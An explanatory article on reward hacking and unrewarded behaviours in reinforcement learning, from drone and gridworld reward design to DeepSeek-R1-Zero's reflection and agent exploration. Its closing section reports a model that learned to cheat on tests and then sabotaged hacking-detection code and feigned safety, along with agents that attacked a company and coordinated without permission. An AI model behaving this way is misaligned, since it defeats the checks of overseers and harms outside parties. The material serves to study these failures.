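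Let β be 0.03, so that the flawed reward is only 3% value. Shifted so that the common state still gives 0, it gives 1.94 at the instrumental goal and 99.97 at the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal now earns 1.94 per step, while always moving on earns about 1.00. Staying is therefore the best policy under the flawed reward, even though it is the worst under the true reward. The flawed reward is so high at the instrumental goal because that state is one step from a reward of 100. An agent that stays there collects the flawed reward at every step, whereas getting back from the common state takes about 100 steps.

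More generally, the main theorem shows that for any fixed minimum degree of confusion, however small, the best policy under the flawed reward gets the worst possible true reward if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The theorem lets us choose the environment after fixing the degree of confusion, so a small enough degree may still be harmless in any one environment. With the numbers above, a β below about 0.02 leaves the best policy unchanged.

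Marklund and colleagues proved the theorem only for this three-state example. They expect similar failures where an agent cannot often return to high-reward states but can easily return to states with high value and little reward. The landing drone is in roughly that position, since it can land only once but can hover for as long as the episode lasts.

They also show how the confusion can arise in a common method, where people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and an algorithm looks for a reward function that explains their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only the rewards within each clip, but they may also consider how promising the final position is. For example, people will probably prefer a clip of the corridor robot picking up the key to one of it walking away, and the algorithm will then assign reward to picking up the key itself. If people judge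 this way, and the clips show single steps from the same state, then with unlimited data the learned reward equals value plus a constant, which is complete confusion (β = 1).

An agent's behaviour in the video game Montezuma's Revenge fits this explanation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on learned rewards. The player has to cross a ladder to reach a key, but one agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues point out that completing the level ends the game, so the agent could earn the reward for completion only once but could keep collecting the learned reward for being on the top rung. They did not measure how closely that learned reward matched the value function, and they acknowledge that their definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases.

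Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they froze the human feedback, so that the learned reward stopped improving. When people kept comparing new clips during training, they could correct such mistakes, much as the dog trainer keeps changing what earns a reward. This correction works only if people can recognise the failure. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which a robot hand learned to place itself between the camera and an object, so that it appeared to the human judges to be holding the object.

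### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

A designer might hope to find a simplified reward that is always safe to increase. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved that this is almost never possible. They describe reward hacking as what happens when increasing an imperfect proxy reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. Formally, a proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

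proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, but true return of π > true return of π′

A proxy reward and a true reward are *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises the proxy return can never lower the true return.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room is worth 1 to the robot's owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 on the proxy, while cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth 2 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, provided that the robot doesn't choose at random whether to clean a room.

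The apparently safe proxy is also hackable once policies can include chance. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and another cleans the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time. The first scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but has a lower true return (1 against 1.9).

This is an instance of their main result. If we allow every policy, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the rewards gives every policy the same return or both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Limiting the comparison to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy does not help. Potential-based shaping is safe because it preserves the order of the policies. But for any finite set of policies with at least two that behave differently, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward.

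Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is strict, since a proxy is hackable if it misorders a single pair of policies, even if training would never produce either. They cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues in which hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings, so hackable proxies often cause it, but not always.

Training on a flawed reward can also help before it does harm. The hovering reward might first teach the drone to stay upright near the pad, a skill it needs for landing, and only later discourage it from landing. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains this pattern geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and each reward function is a direction in the same space. If the proxy and the true reward point in similar directions, following the proxy at first increases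 both. Eventually the policy reaches a boundary of what is possible, such as never leaving the hovering zone, and must turn to move along it. From there, increasing the proxy further may reduce the true return.

The proposed remedy is to stop training when the true return could start to fall, given a limit on how far apart the two directions can be. This guarantees that training stops before the true return falls, but it can give up a lot of reward. One commenter objected that the worst proxies are close to the true reward in familiar situations and then fail completely in new ones. The researchers agreed that their measure of distance often does not match how close two rewards seem in practice, and said that the quantities the method needs are hard to estimate.

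### Why designers add terms anyway

A minimal reward is not always better. Agents complete the dungeon game NetHack so rarely that rewarding only completion gives them practically nothing to learn from. In a Stanford student project, *Learning Obstacle-Avoiding Drone Navigation with PPO and SAC*, Du found that two standard algorithms struggled to fly a drone around obstacles when reward was sparse. Hand-designed rewards and gradually harder tasks improved performance a great deal but did not fully solve the problem.

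A minimal reward can also leave loopholes. In early StarCraft II experiments without shaping, agents learned to leave the area where they controlled their units. The game's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to raise their reward.

Physical controllers often need extra reward terms to protect their hardware, such as the racing drones' penalties on changes in motor commands. A term for steady flight may also describe part of the task. *Autonomous Drone Navigation via Reinforcement Learning*, a project at the Technion in Israel, used penalties for drifting and bonuses for keeping still, and its drone flew successfully in real tests. Precise hovering was one of the project's aims, so the bonus rewarded behaviour the project wanted. The same bonus would be risky if the drone were supposed to land.

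The table compares undiscounted returns under different kinds of reward term in the landing example. Suppose a gentle landing takes five seconds, a rough one takes two seconds of fast flight, and both succeed. The potential is 3 while the drone is near the pad and 0 once the episode ends for any reason.

| Added term | Gentle landing | Rough landing | Hovering for 200 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 0 |
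| Bonus of 0.1 per second of slow flight | 10.5 | 10 | 20 |
| Potential of 3 near the pad | 7 | 7 | −3 |
| Penalty of 0.1 per second of fast flight | 10 | 9.8 | 0 |
| Constraint that forbids fast flight | 10 | Not allowed | 0 |

The *potential* preserves the gap of 10 between landing and hovering, but also the tie between gentle and rough landings. It can help a drone find the pad sooner, but it can't give the drone a lasting incentive to land gently or keep its motors steady if the original reward doesn't. When a motor command alternates between two levels, undiscounted potential-based terms cancel over each cycle, so overall they don't penalise the oscillation.

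Potentials have had a mixed record in robotics for other reasons too. Taylor, Harutyunyan and Bowling point out that the method requires a well-defined potential function, which designers may not have. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based terms with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly, but their results depended much less on the size of the terms, which is useful where designers would otherwise spend a long time adjusting weights.

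A *penalty* does favour gentle landings, and hovering earns nothing extra because a penalty can never add to the score. The danger is instead that the drone will end the episode too soon. If strong wind makes fast corrections unavoidable for 60 seconds, the drone loses 6 on the way down. If it then lands only half the time, the attempt is worth 5 − 6 = −1 on average, and crashing immediately is better unless crashing has its own penalty. Too heavy a penalty can also stop an agent from acting at all, as happened with the aircraft upset-recovery agent.

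A *constraint* keeps the desired way of flying out of the reward. The agent maximises its return subject to a limit, for example that fast flight near the pad must average no more than one second per landing. Skalse and colleagues list constrained reinforcement learning among the alternatives to maximising a reward alone. Once the drone is within the limit, it gains nothing by flying more slowly or for longer, so the constraint does not become another goal to maximise. But someone has to choose the limit, and it may be impossible to meet in strong wind. A limit on the average also allows rare but long stretches of fast flight, such as ten seconds in one landing out of ten.

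A constraint or a small penalty is therefore better than a bonus for making the drone land gently, while a potential is the safer way to guide it towards the pad. Designers who still want a bonus can check before training whether the agent could keep gaining reward by repeating the same actions. They can list the loops that return the agent to the same situation, such as dropping and retrieving a key or letting a shield recover, and add up the extra reward terms over one trip round each loop. If the total for a loop is positive, they can work out how many trips would earn more than finishing the task.

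## Unrewarded behaviour in language models trained by reinforcement

Developers who train language models to solve mathematics problems often reward only a correct final answer and leave the reasoning unscored. Models trained this way tend to write long solutions in which they check their work, notice mistakes and start again. No reward term measures these habits, so they are secondary behaviours. But a language model has usually encountered them before reinforcement learning begins, because in pretraining it learned to predict text by people who also check their work.

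A language model writes in *tokens*, each a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning terms, the state is the question plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the episode ends when the answer is complete. The starting policy is the *base model*, the network that pretraining produced.

The starting policy matters because training barely strengthens an action that the agent rarely tries, as with the corridor robot's key. Reinforcement can therefore amplify an existing habit much more easily than it can create a new one. For example, if a model rechecks its work in one answer in 10,000 and writes 16 answers to each question, only about one question in 625 will produce any rechecking.

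### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known case came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement directly from a base model with 671 billion parameters. They skipped the usual intermediate stage, in which a model imitates worked examples. The reward was

reward = accuracy + format

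with equal weight on each part. For mathematics, accuracy was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For programming problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The format part rewarded the model for putting its reasoning inside a marked section before the answer. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural network to judge the reasoning, because they had found that models exploit such judges in large-scale training.

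The reward therefore measured whether there was a marked reasoning section, but not its length or whether it contained any checking. A long answer also lost no reward unless it reached the length limit. The corridor robot, by contrast, loses return through discounting whenever it takes an unnecessary step.

The training method, GRPO, compares answers to the same question. The model writes 16 answers, and each one's advantage is

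(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If all 16 answers have the right format and four are correct, the average accuracy is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage, so a needless "wait" in a correct solution gets the same credit as the step that solved the problem. Over many questions, the credit for needless pauses averages out if they are equally common in right and wrong answers.

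During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew steadily longer, until it was using hundreds to thousands of tokens to explore a problem. Guo and colleagues also counted ten words they took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that the count rose five- to sevenfold. They highlight an answer from partway through training in which the model interrupts its algebra, announces an "aha moment" and goes back over the problem.

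The word count is harder to interpret because the list includes "but" and "however", which are common in any long argument, and because longer responses would contain more of the listed words even if the model reflected no more often per page. In separate measurements on 500 mathematics questions, described below, correct answers were about eight times as long after training as before. The questions and methods differ, so we can't simply divide one figure by the other, but length alone could account for the rise.

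The timing of "wait" is also ambiguous. The word was almost absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. At step 8,200, the researchers doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in answer length and accuracy to this change. The change may also explain some of the later increase in "wait".

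The model also picked up an unwanted habit of mixing English and Chinese within a single solution. Guo and colleagues suggest that this came from pretraining, which used mostly those two languages. In a smaller model with the same habit, the mixing grew worse during reinforcement until they added a reward for keeping to one language. With that reward, the smaller model did about as well at mathematics and slightly worse at programming. This suggests that the original reward did not favour mixing languages in mathematics and favoured it at most weakly in programming.

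### What the base model could already do

Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, questioned whether reinforcement had created the self-checking. Earlier critics had found reflective phrases in the base models that other groups used to reproduce the result, but had not tested DeepSeek's own. Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek's base model 500 mathematics questions, and it already wrote phrases like "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking".

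They detected reflection by combining a search for a narrow list of phrases, such as "double-check" and "think again", with classification by another language model. The phrase search wrongly counts "check again" in a description of a procedure, for example, and the language model sometimes labels an ordinary next step as a change of mind. Counting only passages that both methods flag removes many of these errors, but misses reflection that uses none of the listed phrases.

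Reflection was more common after reinforcement, so the training amplified it. Liu and colleagues then tested whether reflection helped the finished model. They took questions on which DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. For nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. However, a model may be more likely to reflect when an attempt is already going badly, so reflection could look useless in this comparison even if it rescued some of those attempts. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection may have helped the model explore during training, which this test could not detect.

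They found another possible reason for the longer answers in the training method. The standard version of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. Suppose two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 4,000. Each token in the short answer contributes −0.00058, but each token in the long one contributes only −0.000145. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. Among correct answers, it encourages short ones more.

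Liu and colleagues removed both this division and the one by the standard deviation, then retrained a small version of Alibaba's Qwen model. Answers still grew longer as the reward rose, but they grew less once it levelled off, and wrong answers ended up much shorter than with standard GRPO. So some of the growth accompanied better performance, and some came from a bias in the algorithm. It is less certain how much this bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each answer as a whole and does not show the division by length.

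The prompt can also exaggerate how much reinforcement improves a model. One Qwen model with 7 billion parameters averaged 38.2% on five mathematics benchmarks when given only the question, but 0.0% when the question came inside DeepSeek's instructions. If training starts with those instructions, much of the apparent improvement may come from the model recovering an ability that the prompt had disrupted.

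### Existing habits and later gains

If reinforcement mostly amplifies existing habits, a model that starts with useful ones should improve more. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with two base models of about 3 billion parameters, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama. They trained both to play Countdown, a game in which the player uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

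Both models started with similarly low scores and had identical training. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen had more often shown four habits:

- *verification*, or checking intermediate results
- *backtracking*, or abandoning an approach that isn't working
- *subgoal setting*, or breaking the problem into steps
- *backward chaining*, or working back from the target

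Comparing two models gives weak evidence, because the models differ in many other ways. For a stronger test, Gandhi and colleagues first trained Llama briefly on example solutions that displayed the habits, then repeated the reinforcement, after which Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. It did just as well when the examples showed the same habits but all had wrong answers. When the examples contained no reasoning, or only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%, so longer answers did not help on their own.

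These habits were strongly favoured, and perhaps required, within the 250 training steps. Longer training might eventually have produced a good policy without them.

When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement increased backtracking and verification but reduced subgoal setting and backward chaining. Yet subgoal setting and backward chaining each persisted when Llama had learned only that habit and backtracking. A habit's value can therefore depend on which other habits the model has, just as the value of locking a ramp in hide-and-seek depends on the seekers.

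Counting words would also have missed some of the change. Early in training, Qwen wrote that a result was too high or too low. Later it often tried one combination after another without comment until it found the answer. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes a related attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's training, in which the model learned elaborate self-correction but never used the human-sounding exclamations. A model can check its results without commenting on them, and a reward for the final answer doesn't directly select for the comments.

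Other results also suggest that the starting model matters. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) reports that different base models show different patterns of behaviour, and that training fails if the problems are poorly matched to what the base model can explore. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, reinforcement raised a small Llama model's average score on mathematics benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. After extra pretraining on mathematical text, including questions joined to their answers, the same model started reinforcement at 0.1% and reached 20.7%. The starting score was a poor guide to the gain, presumably because the extra pretraining had supplied methods that the model could not yet use reliably.

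### Where the dispute stands in late 2026

The two sides now disagree about less than the early headlines suggested. DeepSeek's base model already reflected on its work, and reinforcement made it do so more. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's pretraining data contained many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages included answers generated by OpenAI's models. They say this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement could select the good ones. Their account is much closer to amplifying an existing skill than to creating a new one.

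It is still unclear how much the reflection contributed to the higher scores. The Countdown experiments show that such habits can make reinforcement far more effective, but the comparison of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers found no consistent benefit after training. Both could be true if reflection mainly helps a model find good solutions during training. Researchers could settle the question for a large model by retraining it with reflection suppressed and comparing the best scores from the two training runs. These experiments do not rule out that much longer training could produce habits that the base model almost never shows.

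Research from 2026 supports the view that the starting model matters. Xiong and colleagues' unrewarded training, which they compared with latent learning in rats, gives a rough idea of how much a model can improve without being told which answers are right. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks for models already trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Before | Unrewarded training | Rewarded training | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
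|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Unrewarded training produced between 30% and 73% of the improvement that rewarded training did. A researcher who credits the whole improvement to the reward could therefore considerably overestimate its effect.

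Xiong and colleagues also claim that models, like Tolman's rats, do better if an unrewarded phase comes first. The evidence for this is weaker, because the differences in the last two columns are small and each score comes from the point in training with the highest average score. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had the largest difference, 2.5 of the 3.1 points come from five more correct answers on two short competition tests.

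The unrewarded phase may also have unintentionally trained the model to give shorter answers. If every answer has the same advantage, the pushes should cancel out on average at the first step, because the probabilities of all answers can't rise together. But the formula that Xiong and colleagues used divides each answer's push by its length, so each token in a 500-token answer gets twice the push of a token in a 1,000-token answer. The first step therefore favours short answers, whether or not they are right. This could raise scores if the model tends to ramble or run out of space, and it is compatible with Xiong and colleagues' own explanation, that likelier answers tend to be better.

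### An agent that learned to explore more

Language models increasingly work as agents, issuing commands to a computer and responding to the results. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a report from the OpenThoughts-Agent project, examines how reinforcement changed the behaviour of an agent with 8 billion parameters. The agent first learned to imitate another model's work on software bugs. It then trained on short programming puzzles, with a reward of 1 if its code passed the tests and 0 if it failed or ran out of time.

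The researchers compared the agent before and after reinforcement on 100 real software problems, with three runs per problem. They also trained a second agent from the same starting point on the kind of tasks freelancers do. The table shows averages per run.

| Behaviour | Puzzles: before | Puzzles: after | Puzzles: change | Freelance tasks: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens of explicit thinking | 30.3 | 65.4 | +116% | −42% |
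| Self-correcting phrases | 0.63 | 1.14 | +81% | −59% |
| Commands and other tool calls | 31.3 | 40.9 | +31% | −8% |
| Failed tool calls | 5.9 | 8.8 | +48% | not given |
| Tokens in the whole conversation | 18,432 | 23,686 | +29% | +1% |

Some of these increases are smaller than they appear. The agent wrote 53% more text after training on puzzles, so self-correcting phrases became only about 18% more frequent relative to the length of the text. Explicit thinking more than doubled but still made up only about 1% of its text.

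Raoof and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that the agent had found a way to cheat. It made more faulty tool calls, whereas an agent exploiting a fragile checking program would probably make fewer. The proportion of calls that failed rose only from 31.6% to 35.8%, so most of the extra errors came from making more calls. The share of calls that declared a task complete rose from 1.9% to 3.0%, which they consider inconsistent with stopping early to collect an easy reward.

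The third reason is weak on its own, since an agent that had learned to claim success too soon might also declare tasks complete more often. The longer conversations are better evidence against early stopping. Stronger still, the agent solved 18 of the 100 software problems that it had failed before and failed only one that it had solved. If reinforcement had made no difference, and each change were equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 trials. A trick that worked only on the training puzzles would not have produced these gains, but one that also works on the new tests could have.

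Much of the improvement came from the agent finishing more runs. The average score over all runs rose from 0.19 to 0.33, but the average over runs that produced a score fell from 0.652 to 0.541. These figures imply that the share of runs with a score roughly doubled, from about 29% to 61%. Raoof and colleagues explain that the agent now completed many harder problems on which it used to run out of time.

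The second agent's shorter, more direct runs suggest that only some tasks favour exploration. Its reward rose steadily from 0.54 to 0.73 as it learned to stop repeating malformed commands. However, the contrast between the two agents' percentages is only approximate, because the researchers appear to have measured them on different test problems. The same starting agent averaged 0.63 self-correcting phrases in one comparison and 19.7 in the other.

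More exploration eventually lowered the agent's reward. As training on the puzzles continued, the average reward peaked at about 0.51 and then collapsed to about 0.13, while the share of runs that hit the time limit reached roughly 80%. The researchers used a version of the agent from before the collapse. An agent that valued only the return should have stopped exploring once the extra time reduced its reward. The collapse could mean that the agent had come to pursue exploration for its own sake, but training can also overshoot without any such goal.

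The habits a model had before reinforcement mattered here too. After the agent had learned to imitate another agent, reinforcement raised its average score on three sets of tests from 15.1% to 21.7%. Similar training raised the original model's average only from 2.7% to 3.6% without the imitation step.

### When the amplified habit is cheating

Rewarding a model for passing tests can also strengthen cheating, and the harm may extend beyond the tests. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They started with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, either in additional training documents or in its instructions. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's training, choosing tasks whose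 tests a model could pass without solving the problem.

As expected, the model learned to cheat. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in tests unrelated to earning the programming reward. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked simple questions about its goals, half of its responses included private reasoning about appearing safer than it was. It also cooperated with imagined malicious users.

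Training rewarded the model for cheating, but not for sabotage or deception. These unrewarded behaviours most likely came from an association learned in pretraining. In human writing, people who cheat often behave badly in other ways, so reinforcing one kind of misconduct may strengthen the others. This association is a bias, in the sense used earlier, that the model already had before reinforcement learning.

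The researchers tested this explanation with *inoculation prompting*, in which they told the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The reward and the cheating were essentially unchanged, so neither could fully determine what else the model learned. Preventing the cheating or making safety training more varied also reduced the wider misbehaviour. Standard safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in conversation but left problems in agentic tasks.

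The experiment shows that cheating can spread in this way, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The researchers supplied information about cheating and picked tasks they knew were vulnerable, which made cheating much easier to learn.

A less controlled case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents had coordinated without permission. They apparently did so mainly to understand how the evaluation scored them.
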